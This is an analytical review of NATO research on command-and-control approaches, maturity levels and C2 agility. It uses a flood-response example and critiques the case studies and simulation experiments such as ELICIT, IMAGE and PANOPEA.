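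The best way to reconcile the two is to count a right as real if others would act on it, whether or not anyone has used it lately. An observer can look for evidence when a retained right should matter, such as during disagreements, radio failures and visible errors. If none has occurred, an exercise can create one. A clause in an agreement is not enough evidence, because a right can lapse without anyone changing the rules. If the aid group stops receiving the boats' positions, its coordinator can no longer redirect them sensibly, and after a month the crews may expect only the navy to call.

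In the acknowledgements, the leaders of SAS-065 describe their own group as "largely an Edge organisation" because so many members took charge of particular pieces of work. The group also had a chair, two co-chairs and named leaders for its case studies. The description may well be accurate, but the membership list is not enough to confirm it. Readers would also need to know what happened when a member disagreed with the chair.

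### Off the diagonal

SAS-065 drew the approaches along the diagonal because its members believed that movement on one axis needed matching movement on the other two. But their text describes Coordinated C2 as extending a considerable way along the interaction and information axes and only a short way along the decision-rights axis, which would put it off the diagonal.

SAS-085 treated the diagonal as a symbol of balance because the earlier group had no numerical scales to draw it exactly. It concluded that approaches off the diagonal have merit in some circumstances. Some organisations may also have no choice but to work off the diagonal for now. For example, a civil agency can buy new radios this year but may need years to change the law on who can order an evacuation.

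Suppose that during the flood an upstream gate can divert water away from the city and onto farmland where three hundred families live. All four organisations can see the gauges and talk freely, but only a government minister may order the gate open. Information sharing and contact between the organisations are close to the Edge end, but the right to make this decision stays at the centre.

In *Heterogeneous C2*, the SAS-085 annex that compares uniform and mixed approaches, Davis and Huber write that a military force may share information widely and still restrict decisions tightly when a local action could have strategic consequences. For example, national leaders may reserve for themselves the decision to strike a mosque or to return fire in an area full of civilians.

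Davis and Huber call it misleading to explain such cases away by treating the restrictions as part of the commander's intent and all the remaining rights as widely delegated. They are right, because with enough restrictions written into the intent, even the most centralised force could pass for an Edge organisation.

Leaving the diagonal in the other direction, by giving people broad decision rights but little information, is usually more dangerous. Boat crews who may choose their own routes but never see the gauge readings could steer into the water released by the gate. When information is shared widely but decisions are centralized, the crews at least know enough to warn the minister.

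Sharing information widely also carries a risk, however. In a 2012 white paper that SAS-085 quotes, the chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff warned that a commander in a networked force can easily reach down to the lowest level and "take over the fight". A minister who can watch every boat on a screen may start to direct the boats as well as the gate.

### Several approaches at once

A coalition can mix approaches. Davis and Huber list five ways a collective can do this. Its positions on the three axes may not match, or it may use different approaches for different groups of entities, functions, phases or geographic areas.

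All five approaches could occur in the same flood, so no single one would describe the whole response. The army and navy, which train together, might write a shared plan for evacuation while only linking their plans for supplies. The aid group might agree only to a boundary with the army but work closely with the civil agency in the shelters. After the water falls, the soldiers may need only an agreed date to leave by.

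Davis and Huber illustrate the problem with an imaginary coalition. NATO's members use Edge C2 among themselves and have more limited arrangements with Ally A and Ally B, which have almost nothing to do with each other. NATO may have achieved exactly what it wanted by matching how closely partners worked together to how much they trusted one another, even though the coalition's average looks unimpressive.

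An average can be badly misleading. Suppose one pair of organisations sits at (0.2, 0.2, 0.2) and another at (0.8, 0.8, 0.8). Their average is (0.5, 0.5, 0.5), the middle of the cube, where neither pair is operating. The average also lies on the diagonal, as it always will if every part does and the analyst gives each part the same weight on all three axes. SAS-085's remark that a mixed collective is, in aggregate, off the diagonal therefore holds only if at least one of those conditions fails.

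Davis and Huber preferred to report a range of approaches and describe who used which and when. They conceded that such accounts depend heavily on the narrator's judgement and integrity. A formula for an overall grade would also require judgement, because someone has to choose the weights. To show this, they graded the same mix of approaches in four scenarios, from one that NATO dominated to one in which it only supported Ally A, and the overall grade varied substantially.

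Their method also changes what the decision-rights axis measures. SAS-065 asked how much each entity had ceded to the collective, whereas a chart of NATO's dealings with Ally A and Ally B describes particular relationships. The relationships are more informative for a mixed coalition, but the two kinds of score are not directly comparable.

In *Cyber and the Cube*, Kalloniatis and Bowles (2024) apply the approach space to cyber operations and propose mixing approaches by type of resource, allocating decision rights according to the availability of the resources involved. They distinguish presence-based operations, in which a force first spends a long time inside an opponent's network, from event-based operations, in which people in the field use a ready-made tool for an immediate local effect. They intend their construct, which also draws on mosaic warfare and swarming, to give local commanders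 more power.

The reasoning, according to Salmond, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) in *Cyber C2*, is that militaries largely treat cyber tools as scarce and exquisite. Presence-based operations can indeed take months or years to prepare, and an opponent who discovers the intrusion can shut it out, so using it for a small gain may waste that work. Kalloniatis and Bowles argue that this matters much less for event-based tools, since a local commander may need only a brief advantage.

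The same rule would make sense in the flood. With only two helicopters and many urgent calls, the four organisations have good reason to assign helicopters centrally. If they have sixty small boats, each district can have its own and decide where to send them. The collective would then operate in two parts of the approach space at once, and the arrangement could change if forty boats broke down.

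Availability cannot be the only test, though. Opening the floodgate uses up no scarce resource, but the minister still has good reason to keep that decision. Cyber tools raise the same problem because their effects often cross jurisdictions and, as Salmond and colleagues point out, can blur the line between tactical and strategic action. A local commander may have plenty of event-based tools and still need permission to use one on a network that also serves a hospital.

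## Maturity levels and C2 agility

The approach that suits the first night of a flood may be wrong a week later, and a collective that knows only one approach cannot switch. SAS-065 designed its maturity levels around this problem. Each level describes which approaches a collective can use and, from Level 3 upwards, whether it can tell which one fits and change to it.

### The five levels

In NATO's maturity model, each level is a toolkit of approaches.

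| Level | Approaches in the toolkit | Recognition and switching |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Conflicted C2 | None |
| 2 | De-Conflicted C2 | None |
| 3 | De-Conflicted and Coordinated C2 | Tell two kinds of situation apart and switch between two approaches |
| 4 | De-Conflicted, Coordinated and Collaborative C2 | Tell three kinds apart and switch among three approaches |
| 5 | De-Conflicted, Coordinated, Collaborative and Edge C2 | Choice of approach is "emergent"; switch among four approaches |

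Conflicted C2 drops out after Level 1, presumably because ignoring one's neighbours takes no skill.

Suppose the four organisations in the flood are at Level 3. First they have to choose an approach. The river is rising slowly and each bank has its own problems, so they agree on a boundary between their areas and coordinate no further. On the third day the levee fails, and somebody has to notice that the boundary no longer works. The four then have to switch approaches, setting up joint planning meetings and exchanging road reports in the middle of an evacuation.

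They can fail at any of these points. Even noticing requires a staff to know both which approach suits which kind of situation and what situation it is in. Officers who have learned the first perfectly will still miss the moment if nobody tells them about the levee.

SAS-065 wrote much more about recognising situations than about switching between approaches. Its only paragraph on switching explains why it matters but not how to do it. At Level 5 a collective still has to move among its four approaches, but the group described the choice of approach as emergent, apparently because an Edge collective can take on the behaviour of the others without anyone deciding that it should. This makes the top level hard to assess, because there is no separate decision to look for, and a collective that drifts into an unsuitable pattern may leave much the same records as one that adopts a suitable pattern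 on purpose.

*Description of Maturity Levels for NNEC C2*, an early SAS-065 paper, treated maturity levels and C2 approaches as the same thing. Only its top level, "Agile C2", included the ability to recognise and adopt a fitting approach. The final model separates levels from approaches and requires this ability from Level 3, which makes more sense because a collective with just two approaches already has to know when to use each.

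SAS-065 traced the idea of C2 maturity to the Network-Centric Maturity Model in *Understanding Information Age Warfare* (2001), by Alberts, Garstka, Hayes and Signori. Software engineers already had maturity models. The best known, the Capability Maturity Model from Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute, also has five levels, from improvised work to processes that an organisation measures and keeps improving. A software firm is expected to stop improvising as it moves up those levels, but a coalition that moves up NATO's levels keeps its earlier approaches and returns to them whenever they fit. The software levels also grade how well an organisation manages its work, whereas getting better at de-confliction does not move a coalition above NATO's Level 2.

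### Networked, mature and successful

The 2001 model called the more networked approaches more "mature". SAS-065 instead called approaches near the Edge corner "more network-centric" and reserved "mature" for organisations that can choose well among several approaches. Neither term describes whether an organisation succeeds.

A flood response can be highly networked without being mature. Its organisations may all share a live picture and act on it because they have never worked any other way, which leaves them nothing to fall back on when the network goes down. In a mature response, the organisations could work in any of the four ways, but they may choose to divide the area between them and hardly network at all, because the work on one bank of the river has little to do with the work on the other. Either response may still fail to protect the town if it has too few boats.

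SAS-065 did not always distinguish these ideas. Elsewhere in its report, the group equated higher maturity with better C2 performance. It also matched each level to a grade of operational capability, from "stand alone" to "transformed" operations. The match is reasonable if it means only that a given level provides good enough C2 for operations of that grade. The group was clearer when it separated C2 effectiveness, which it assessed by shared awareness and understanding, from operational effectiveness. A headquarters can have a good shared understanding of the situation and still fail in its operation. The group said that operational effectiveness should decide which approach to use.

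Later work repeated the same confusion. *The Influence of Harmonization Levels on Multi-Domain Operations Effectiveness* (Valaker, Stensrud et al., 2020) uses SAS-143's notion of "C2 variety", which covers both how freely an entity spreads decision rights, contact and information internally and how many ways of working with others it has available. The organisations in the first flood response would score high on one part and low on the other.

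### What each step up requires

SAS-065 listed what a collective needs in order to add each approach.

| Step | What participants must do | What they need |
|---|---|---|
| Conflicted to De-Conflicted | Spot possible conflicts and set limits or boundaries | Limited communication among a few people, confined to the limits and boundaries |
| De-Conflicted to Coordinated | Agree on some common aims and link their plans | A coordination process, and enough communication to support it |
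| Coordinated to Collaborative | Build common aims, understanding and trust, write one plan, and prepare their own plans in parallel | Collaborative processes, a robust shared working environment and systems that work together closely |
| Collaborative to Edge | Develop shared aims, awareness and understanding | Doctrine that moves power to the edge, and a secure, robust network that reaches every participant |

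Money can buy much of what is in the right-hand column, but not the trust in the third row. SAS-065 thought that organisations could mature partly through policy and training, whereas collectives mature mainly by spending time working together. Nobody can order the aid group to trust the army, for example. The members of a collective may also be at different maturity levels.

The listed requirements all concern adding an approach rather than judging when to use it. A collective could build the network, adopt the doctrine and develop the shared understanding, yet stay with Edge C2 when dividing the area with a line on the map would have worked better.

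### Requisite maturity

Reiner Huber, a co-chair of SAS-065, suggested the term "requisite maturity" for the maturity level that an organisation's missions require. The term echoes the cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby's principle of requisite variety, which holds that a controller needs enough different responses to counter the disturbances it faces; a thermostat that can only turn on the heating, for example, cannot cool a room that is too hot.

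An organisation with too little maturity can fail because it lacks the approach a mission needs. But more maturity than it needs wastes money on networks and time on building shared awareness. SAS-065 reasoned that developing Level 3 might not be worth the effort if de-confliction were enough for every mission a coalition might face. For example, a coastguard and a port authority whose work overlaps only in one shipping channel could spend months rehearsing joint plans they will never use, which would take time from other training.

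The report is inconsistent about whether more maturity is always better. Its introduction describes Level 5 as "always sought" because it contains every form of collective C2, but the later discussion says that more maturity "is not always desirable". The second position fits the argument about cost better. The difference may matter little for NATO, since the group believed the alliance's likely missions were complex enough to call for the higher levels.

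SAS-065 also made a case for keeping some spare capability. Switching approaches in the middle of a crisis is hard, so a collective may do better to start with a more demanding approach than it needs and stay there. Maintaining an Edge organisation through a quiet period, for example, might be easier than creating one after a disaster strikes. The group called these hypotheses that still needed testing. If they are right, some forces should focus on one approach that works almost everywhere, and the case for a large toolkit of approaches is weaker.

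### Agility as a share of situations

SAS-085 made agility measurable. NATO's *C2 Agility Theory*, a tutorial on the group's work, defines agility as "the capability to successfully effect, cope with and/or exploit changes in circumstances". The change may be external, such as a peaceful area turning hostile, or internal, such as the force losing its own network to a cyberattack. Success means staying within acceptable bounds of effectiveness, efficiency and risk.

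The endeavour space is the range of missions and circumstances that an entity may face. An entity's agility is the share of that space in which it succeeds:

agility = region of success ÷ whole endeavour space

In one Canadian simulation, for example, De-Conflicted C2 succeeded in 27 of 54 sets of circumstances, for a score of 0.50.

Some of this success is passive, meaning that the entity copes without doing anything new. A sea wall that is already high enough provides passive agility. Active agility requires acting in time, such as by bringing in pumps. SAS-085 made a related distinction for C2 between approach agility, which is the region that one approach covers by itself, and manoeuvre agility, which is the ability to recognise the fitting approach and move to it in time. An organisation with perfect manoeuvre agility succeeds wherever at least one of its approaches would, so its score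 is the union of the regions that those approaches cover.

An invented example shows how this works. A force faces 100 situations, all equally important.

| Approaches available | Situations in which the force succeeds |
|---|---|
| De-Conflicted C2 | 20 |
| Coordinated C2 | 35 |
| Edge C2 | 60 |
| De-Conflicted and Edge C2, with perfect switching | 75 |
| All three, with perfect switching | 77 |

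De-Conflicted and Edge C2 have 80 successes in total but cover 75 situations, because both work in five of them. De-Conflicted C2 has the lowest score of the three approaches, but it works in 15 situations where Edge C2 fails. Coordinated C2 scores higher than De-Conflicted C2 but adds only two situations to the 75, because at least one of the other two approaches also works in 33 of the 35 situations where it succeeds.

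Suppose an Edge force switches correctly in only 80% of the 15 extra cases. It gains 12 situations instead of 15, and the pair covers 72. Perfecting the switch would add three more situations, while learning Coordinated C2 would add two at most, so this force should practise switching before it adds another approach.

Even 72 is generous, because it assumes that the force never switches when it should have stayed put. In 55 of the 100 situations, Edge C2 succeeds and De-Conflicted C2 fails. If *r* is the share of the 15 extra cases in which the force switches correctly, and *f* is the share of those 55 in which it switches by mistake, then

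situations covered = 60 + 15*r* − 55*f*

With *r* at 0.8 and *f* at 0.1, the force succeeds in 66.5 situations on average. Once *f* passes about 0.22, the average falls below 60, and the force would do better without the second approach.

A force with only De-Conflicted and Edge C2 does not fit any level of NATO's maturity scale, because Level 5 also includes the two approaches in between. Yet it covers 75 situations if it switches perfectly, while a Level 3 force, with De-Conflicted and Coordinated C2, could cover 55 at most. SAS-065 might reply that an Edge collective can behave in the other ways whenever it needs to, but that would need checking in each case. The levels are a reasonable guide to what an organisation has learned, but they are a poor substitute for testing which situations it can handle.

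### Who writes the list of situations

The agility score depends heavily on which situations an analyst lists and how much weight each one gets. Suppose the 15 situations where De-Conflicted C2 works and Edge C2 does not are routine jobs that make up half of the force's real missions, and the other 85 share the remaining half equally. De-Conflicted C2 would then score about 53% and Edge C2 about 35%, which reverses their ranking even though each approach still works in the same situations as before.

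An analyst can get the same result without announcing any weights by describing the routine jobs in finer detail. For example, slow floods on the north and south banks can be counted as one situation or two. The standard of success also matters, since a force that evacuates a town by noon meets a noon deadline but misses a dawn one. And a plain count treats every failure alike, whether the result is a late delivery or a flooded village.

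SAS-085's experimenters built their endeavour spaces by combining every value of a few chosen variables, which differed between simulations. One simulation varied the number of pirates and the weather, and another varied the quality of battlefield communications. This is a sound way to compare approaches within one simulation, but a score of 0.50 in the piracy simulation cannot be compared with a score of 0.50 in a land battle. Neither score predicts how often a real force would succeed, unless the simulated conditions occur about as often in reality as they do in the endeavour space.

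### Giving the endeavour space dimensions

NATO's SAS-143 group took up this problem in 2018. In its slides, the group called the endeavour space "just a fluffy cloud" compared with the three measured axes of the approach space, and asked how endeavours differ from a C2 point of view.

*A Suggestion for Endeavour Space Dimensions* (Johansson, Carlerby and Alberts, 2018) proposed three dimensions. Coupling, which SAS-143 called interdependence, is how strongly the parts of a situation affect one another, as when pumping out one town floods the next. Dynamics is how fast and how far the situation can change. Tractability is how well someone can describe and understand the situation, and it also determines how likely surprises are.

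Splitting each dimension in two gives eight types of endeavour. Railway traffic is tightly coupled, slow to change and tractable, while a nuclear plant is tightly coupled, highly dynamic and hard to understand. Terrorist cells are loosely coupled, dynamic and intractable. Disciplined military operations are also loosely coupled and dynamic, but they are more tractable because the participants follow known rules.

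The paper's example of something intractable, tightly coupled and slow to change is a mechanical watch. A watchmaker would find a watch tractable, however, so the third dimension, tractability, depends on the observer. Johansson and his co-authors recognised this when they stressed that different entities perceive the same endeavour differently. An experienced river authority and a newly arrived battalion could therefore place the same flood at different points in the endeavour space. Comparing their agility requires a description of the flood that does not depend on either of them.

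The proposal also leaves open the most practical question, which is when each C2 approach is appropriate. Johansson and colleagues observed that traditional C2 can usually handle tractable, slow-moving situations, but wrote that nobody had yet answered this question exactly. This is awkward for the maturity model, which requires organisations at Level 3 and above to judge which approach is appropriate.

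A first test of the dimensions, reported in *An initial assessment of the Endeavour Space dimensions* (Johansson, Bjurling and colleagues, 2019), went poorly. Fifty-six people in eight teams played easy, medium and hard versions of ELICIT, the fact-sharing task. To make the task less tractable, the experimenters changed the number of facts and the proportion of useless ones. They made it more dynamic with time limits and waves of new facts, and increased interdependence by sending more facts to the wrong people. Players rated each dimension on a questionnaire during and after each game.

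The ratings did not differ between the three versions on any dimension, and the questions about interdependence had poor validity and reliability. Players who gave worse ratings found the task harder, and those who found it harder tended to do worse, though most of these links were weak. The researchers thought that more data would have confirmed the effects of their changes. That is optimistic, because people who are struggling may rate everything as difficult whichever version they play. The players were students with no military background, so officers might respond differently. All the teams were hierarchies, so the experiment could not show which approach suits which kind of endeavour.

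Researchers close to SAS-143 had not settled on these dimensions by 2020. Valaker and colleagues, who drew heavily on the group's unfinished work, instead described the environment by its uncertainty and ambiguity. They argued that close collaboration helps most when both are high.

### Putting agility into practice

SAS-104 tried to move these ideas out of the research groups between 2014 and 2017. Its main practical finding, according to NATO's report on the work, was that to be agile, organisations must develop several approaches before an operation begins and practise moving between them. In the invented example, this preparation increases the number of situations covered from 72 to 75. For the flood, it means rehearsing the day the levee fails, including the hours after the old boundary stops applying and before joint planning starts.

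The group also found that awareness of the ideas had spread faster than their adoption. Organisations in Britain, the Netherlands and Australia were trying to apply them, and some had developed new concepts and doctrine. The finding about adoption is more credible than the one about awareness, because raising awareness was one of SAS-104's own objectives and its members had good reason to see progress there. Their output, 43 papers and six courses for military officers, also mostly served to raise awareness.

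SAS-104 considered the ability to observe and measure C2 agility critical to mission success, and reported that several countries were developing ways to assess it. Commanders need these assessments to see whether a headquarters is agile enough for its missions and to design exercises that improve its agility. But as long as each country tests headquarters against its own list of situations, the same headquarters could pass one country's assessment and fail another's.

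## How the models were tested and what was found

NATO's researchers tested their models in case studies of past operations and in experiments. The case studies describe real coalitions, but researchers cannot rerun an event like Hurricane Katrina to see how a different C2 approach would have worked. They can rerun a simulated crisis hundreds of times, but the simulation includes only the behaviour its programmers put in.

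### Evidence from past operations

SAS-065 sorted the cases in its NATO report into combat and exercises, peace operations, simple disasters and complex disasters. The cases included the Bosnia and Kosovo operations, the Elbe flood, Hurricane Katrina and the 2004 Indian Ocean tsunami.

The people in these operations had never heard of the approach space, so analysts had to translate their records into its terms. For decision rights, SAS-065 supplied a scale whose five steps also define the five approaches. An analyst who finds a shared plan therefore uses the same observation to classify the operation as Collaborative C2 and to place it on the axis. This coding can show that the vocabulary is usable, but it is not independent evidence that each approach occupies its own region.

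Two findings from the cases shaped the later work, and the first concerns failure. *International Multi-Experimentation Analysis on C2 Agility* (Alberts, Bernier and Manso, 2013) reports that SAS-065 attributed the lack of success in particular endeavours to an inability to adopt the right approach, which in every such case was a more networked one. The group traced this inability to a lack of trust and of ways to collaborate, incompatible systems, poor information sharing, and cultural differences, above all between military and civilian organisations. It also suggested that a collective may end up with the wrong approach because its members never notice that it doesn't fit, because the situation changes, or because they see the problem but have no other approach available. The theory of C2 agility developed from these explanations.

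Every failure was attributed to too little coordination, which is suspicious. Analysts studying networking will look for missing links, and in hindsight a missing phone call is easier to spot than a week of unnecessary coordination meetings. Still, perhaps no coalition in the sample suffered from too much joint planning.

The other finding is that entities in complex endeavours normally use a mixture of approaches. NATO's final report from SAS-085 says the earlier cases showed different approaches in use side by side, without the entities necessarily converging over time. This finding is more convincing because SAS-065 had set out to help NATO's partners move toward one uniform, networked C2 system, and the researchers concluded from the cases that uniformity was often neither feasible nor useful.

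SAS-085 found that the headquarters of the UN mission in Rwanda in 1993 and 1994 had a Conflicted relationship with the Bangladeshi contingent, a De-Conflicted one with France, a Coordinated one with Ghana and a Collaborative one with Belgium. The analysts attributed the differences to the maturity of each contingent and the trust between leaders.

For this and seven other operations, SAS-085 used a method much like its predecessor's. Analysts divided each operation into phases. For each phase they recorded, where they could, how complex the situation was, which approach it required, which approach the collective used and the collective's resulting position on the three axes. They also noted whether the collective engaged in "self-monitoring", meaning that it tracked how its own C2 was working.

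After the 2004 earthquake near Lake Garda in Italy, the local civil protection network began with Edge C2 and moved to Coordinated C2 as the situation became simpler. Its members, who included bankers, students and housewives, took part in local exercises every two or three weeks. After the 2010 earthquake in Haiti, the responders stayed at Conflicted or De-Conflicted C2 while the situation was at its most complex, although individuals ignored organisational boundaries to save lives.

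SAS-085 attributed the Italian success mainly to preparation. That is plausible, but the Italians relied on their own resources, while Haiti depended almost entirely on international aid after a far more destructive earthquake. The effect of the C2 approach therefore cannot be separated from the effects of preparation, resources and the scale of the destruction.

The Garda case also casts doubt on SAS-085's tentative conclusion that self-monitoring is necessary for switching approaches. The group drew this conclusion because it saw no switching in the cases without self-monitoring. The Garda responders did switch, but their case file contains no evidence of self-monitoring, probably because the researchers added the concept long after they had filled in the Garda template. The researchers also wrote their twelve specific hypotheses after designing the template and, for some cases, after finishing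 the analysis. The cases are therefore more useful for suggesting hypotheses than for testing them.

### How ELICIT works

Most of the experimental evidence comes from ELICIT, the fact-sharing task about a planned terrorist attack. A run goes like this:

1. The experimenters assign each participant a place in an organisation, and set who may contact whom and which shared websites each may use.
2. The software hands out short facts, called factoids, in several waves. Nobody receives enough of them to solve the whole problem alone.
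3. Participants send factoids directly to one another, post them on a website, or pull them from one.
4. When participants think they know part of the answer, they submit it.
5. The software logs every action, so researchers can calculate how far the facts spread, how many people were right and how long they took.

SAS-065 used 26 runs with human players at Boston University and the Naval Postgraduate School, 13 with a hierarchy and 13 with an Edge organisation. It treated the hierarchy as an approximation of De-Conflicted C2. In *N2C2M2 validation using abELICIT*, Manso (2012) reports a clear result: the Edge teams shared more information, understood more of the problem together, gave more correct answers and were faster relative to their effort.

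SAS-065 limited this conclusion to "the types of tasks studied". The limit matters because ELICIT has one correct answer, and participants can only find all of it by sharing facts, so an organisation that lets everyone see everything starts with a large advantage. The runs also compared rules rather than observed behaviour, and Stanton and colleagues had found that the two can differ widely in ELICIT.

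ELICIT also cannot test the weakest step in the network-centric argument, from shared awareness to self-synchronisation. Manso points out that the task has no vehicles, bridges or weapons, and that participants' answers have no effect on the environment. Researchers using ELICIT apply the term "self-synchronisation" only to agreement in what participants think.

### All five approaches

A later set of 18 human runs recreated all five approaches. Manso's summary ranks the approaches from 1 (best) to 5 (worst), with some ties.

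| Measure | Conflicted | De-Conflicted | Coordinated | Collaborative | Edge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reach of shared information | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Correct understanding | 5 | 3 | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| Effectiveness | 5 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 2 |
| Efficiency in time | 5 | 4 | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Efficiency in effort | 5 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 3 |

Teams using Edge C2 spread information best, but teams using Collaborative C2 used it to get better results with less effort. This does not fit well with the theory, under which each step toward the Edge corner should help. However, there were fewer than four runs per approach on average, so a couple of unusually good or bad teams could change the order, and ranks do not show how large the gaps were.

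Manso then replaced the players with software agents in a version of the task called abELICIT. Agents take few resources to run and do exactly what the experimenter specifies, whereas the human players had behaved unpredictably. The agent runs again supported the claim that more networked approaches produce more shared information, shared awareness and agreement. But Coordinated C2 used effort most efficiently, which contradicted the hypothesis that more networked approaches would also be more efficient.

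The result makes sense if every extra message takes work and many messages repeat what the recipient already knows. But efficiency doesn't make Coordinated C2 the best choice overall. It came fourth out of five for effectiveness in the human runs, and in SAS-085's later scoring of abELICIT it succeeded in almost none of the circumstances.

### Turning the cube into numbers

SAS-065 had placed its approaches in the space by judgement. SAS-085 wanted to calculate positions, and each of its six experiments used its own measures.

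| Experiment | Decision rights | Interactions | Information |
|---|---|---|---|
| ELICIT-IDA | Participants with decision rights ÷ all participants | Square root of the number of posts, pulls and shares, scaled from 0 to 1 | Average share of factoids received |
| ELICIT-TRUST | Participants with decision rights ÷ all participants | Average number of links used | Average share of factoids received |
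| abELICIT | Participants with decision rights ÷ all participants | Average network reach of each participant | Average information accessed by each participant |
| IMAGE | Decisions allocated to the collective ÷ all possible decisions | Joint activities ÷ all activities | Gap between what participants know and the true situation |
| WISE | 1 − betweenness centrality | Average of four network measures | Headquarters' awareness scores, combined with a measure of network centrality |
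| PANOPEA | Information that frigates and helicopters collect directly | Communications ÷ intelligence alerts | Alerts received ÷ alerts sent |

Betweenness centrality is a measure of how often one participant lies on the shortest route between others.

For ELICIT-IDA, the scaling of interactions can be written as

*I* = √(*T* ÷ *T*max)

where *T* is the number of transactions in a run and *T*max is the largest number observed. A run with a quarter of the maximum traffic scores 0.5.

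*C2 Approaches* (Alberts, Bernier and colleagues, 2013) gives the intended positions for this experiment. De-Conflicted and Coordinated C2 both have a decision-rights score of 0.059, Collaborative C2 has 0.294 and Edge C2 has 1, corresponding to one, five and all 17 of the participants. So the experiment did not distinguish De-Conflicted from Coordinated C2 by decision rights.

A larger problem is that the experiments used the same name for different measures. The ELICIT versions measured how widely decision rights were spread, while IMAGE measured how many of those rights the entities had ceded. A collective with one all-powerful coordinator would therefore score near 0 by the ELICIT formula and 1 by the IMAGE formula. WISE and PANOPEA inferred decision rights from the shape of a network or the flow of information instead of counting them.

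SAS-085 considered the variety of measures an advantage, since a result that holds under several measures is less likely to depend on any one of them. That is a good argument for information, because the experiments measured roughly the same quantity, though imperfectly, but a poor one for decision rights, where an average across the experiments has no clear meaning.

### Four simulation platforms

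The six experiments ran on four platforms, with software agents in place of people.

- **ELICIT** supplied three experiments. ELICIT-IDA varied network damage, misleading noise and the difficulty of the task. In ELICIT-TRUST, agents judged how willing and competent the others were and dealt with those they trusted most. The third was abELICIT.
- **IMAGE**, from Canada, simulated a failing state after years of civil war. Soldiers, government departments and aid groups tried to stabilise it while the experimenters varied delays in information, the number of rebels, the severity of the crisis and whether one organisation dropped out.
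- **PANOPEA**, from Italy, put two naval coalitions against pirates off the Horn of Africa, with changes in weather, pirate numbers, misleading information and the quality of decision-making.
- **WISE**, from Britain, simulated a brigade clearing insurgents from a city, with good or poor communications. It compared only De-Conflicted and Collaborative C2.

The researchers combined the data in a meta-analysis, which draws one set of conclusions from several experiments. They agreed on hypotheses beforehand, tested each available approach in every circumstance, and used a statistical model that subtracted differences between platforms. Without that correction, an approach tested mainly on easy missions would look better than one tested on hard ones.

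The combined endeavour space had 231 circumstances. The three ELICIT experiments supplied 141 of them, or 61%, so the multi-platform result still depends heavily on one fact-sharing task. (SAS-085's table lists 54 circumstances for WISE, but the rows add up to 231 only if WISE had four.)

### More networked approaches succeeded more often

Each agility score below is the average success of an approach across the circumstances in one experiment. The last column is the model's estimate for all six experiments.

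| Approach | ELICIT-IDA | ELICIT-TRUST | abELICIT | IMAGE | WISE | PANOPEA | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conflicted | – | 0.04 | – | 0.39 | – | – | 0.09 |
| De-Conflicted | 0.06 | 0.06 | – | 0.50 | 0.21 | 0.13 | 0.14 |
| Coordinated | 0.10 | 0.06 | 0.02 | 0.54 | – | – | 0.20 |
| Collaborative | 0.26 | 0.18 | 0.13 | 0.89 | 0.42 | 0.47 | 0.39 |
| Edge | 0.55 | 0.46 | 0.33 | – | – | 0.63 | 0.59 |

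A more networked approach never scored below a less networked one. The effect of the approach was statistically significant (*F*(4,11) = 30.68, *p* < 0.001), as were seven of the ten comparisons between pairs. The three comparisons among Conflicted, De-Conflicted and Coordinated C2 were not significant. In these simulations, moving from only agreeing on boundaries to a modest amount of coordination brought no reliable gain, but moving to a shared plan brought a large one.

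The scores also rose faster toward the Edge end, and Alberts and colleagues fitted a curve that matched them almost perfectly. We can learn little from that fit, because the curve has three adjustable numbers for only five points, and they assumed that the five approaches are equally far apart.

### Having more approaches added little

SAS-085's case for agility depends on organisations benefiting from the ability to switch approaches, but none of the simulations let a collective change its approach during a run. To estimate the value of switching, the researchers took the best result achieved in each circumstance by any approach at a given maturity level. This assumes that a collective always switches to the best approach, without effort or delay.

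On average, a full toolkit scored only 0.003 higher than the most networked approach in it, or 0.3% of the endeavour space. The difference was statistically significant, but the researchers doubted that it mattered in practice. Higher maturity levels scored better, almost entirely because they included a more networked approach.

The average somewhat understates the gain from switching. Seven of its 18 comparisons concern Levels 1 and 2, which contain only one approach each, so the gain there had to be zero. Excluding them raises the average to about 0.0045. The published tables are also inconsistent. In ELICIT-IDA, Level 5 scores 0.61 and Edge C2 alone scores 0.55, a difference of 0.06, but the table of gains lists it as 0.014. Even 0.06 is a modest gain for perfect switching among four approaches.

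The hypothetical force in the previous section gained a good deal from adding De-Conflicted C2 to Edge C2, but SAS-085's simulations produced few situations in which such an addition helps. When the researchers broke ties in favour of the more networked approach, the most networked approach available was the best in every circumstance in IMAGE, WISE and PANOPEA. It was not the best in 6.5% of circumstances in ELICIT-TRUST and 18.5% in ELICIT-IDA, but the average of this percentage across all the experiments did not differ significantly from zero.

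When ties went to the less networked approach, the most networked one was unnecessary in about a third of circumstances on average, and in 75% in PANOPEA. SAS-085 took this as support for its hypothesis that no single approach is always the most appropriate. The result does support the claim that a simpler approach is often good enough, but it gives much less support to the claim that an Edge force will fail unless it can switch approaches.

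The researchers attributed the small gain from switching to the simulated circumstances, which were mostly harder and easier versions of the same challenge. An Edge organisation that can cope with severe network damage will also cope with mild damage, so switching should matter more when problems differ in kind. The simulations also left out the cost of training and equipping a highly networked force. Both points are reasonable explanations of why the experiments might have missed the benefits of switching, but they are not evidence that those benefits exist.

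### Degraded networks

SAS-085 hypothesised that more networked approaches would hold their intended positions better under stress. The group expected this even of Edge C2, which depends on a network that reaches everyone and so might seem likely to suffer most when the network fails.

In *Coping with Degraded or Denied Environments in the C2 Approach Space* (2013), Bernier, Chan and colleagues tested this by plotting every run of an approach according to its interactions and information. They then measured the area inside the tightest outline around the points, like a rubber band around pins. A small area meant that changes in circumstances had barely shifted the collective's position on the plot.

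The results did not support the hypothesis, because the areas did not differ significantly between approaches (*F*(4,11) = 0.81, *p* = 0.54). The results also varied between experiments. Edge C2 had the smallest area in ELICIT-IDA (0.001) but the largest in PANOPEA (0.036). In IMAGE, Collaborative C2 had an area of 0.221, compared with 0.009 for De-Conflicted C2.

Area is also an imperfect test of the hypothesis, because a collective can stay in one small region that is far from the intended one. In ELICIT-IDA, agents that shared information only through websites never reached the intended level of information, while those that also messaged one another almost always exceeded it.

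Bernier and colleagues concluded that networked approaches do better under stress because they remain in a favourable part of the space, even though they move around within it. Edge collectives did retain very high levels of information on average, but network damage could not lower their decision-rights scores because the allocation of those rights stayed fixed during the runs.

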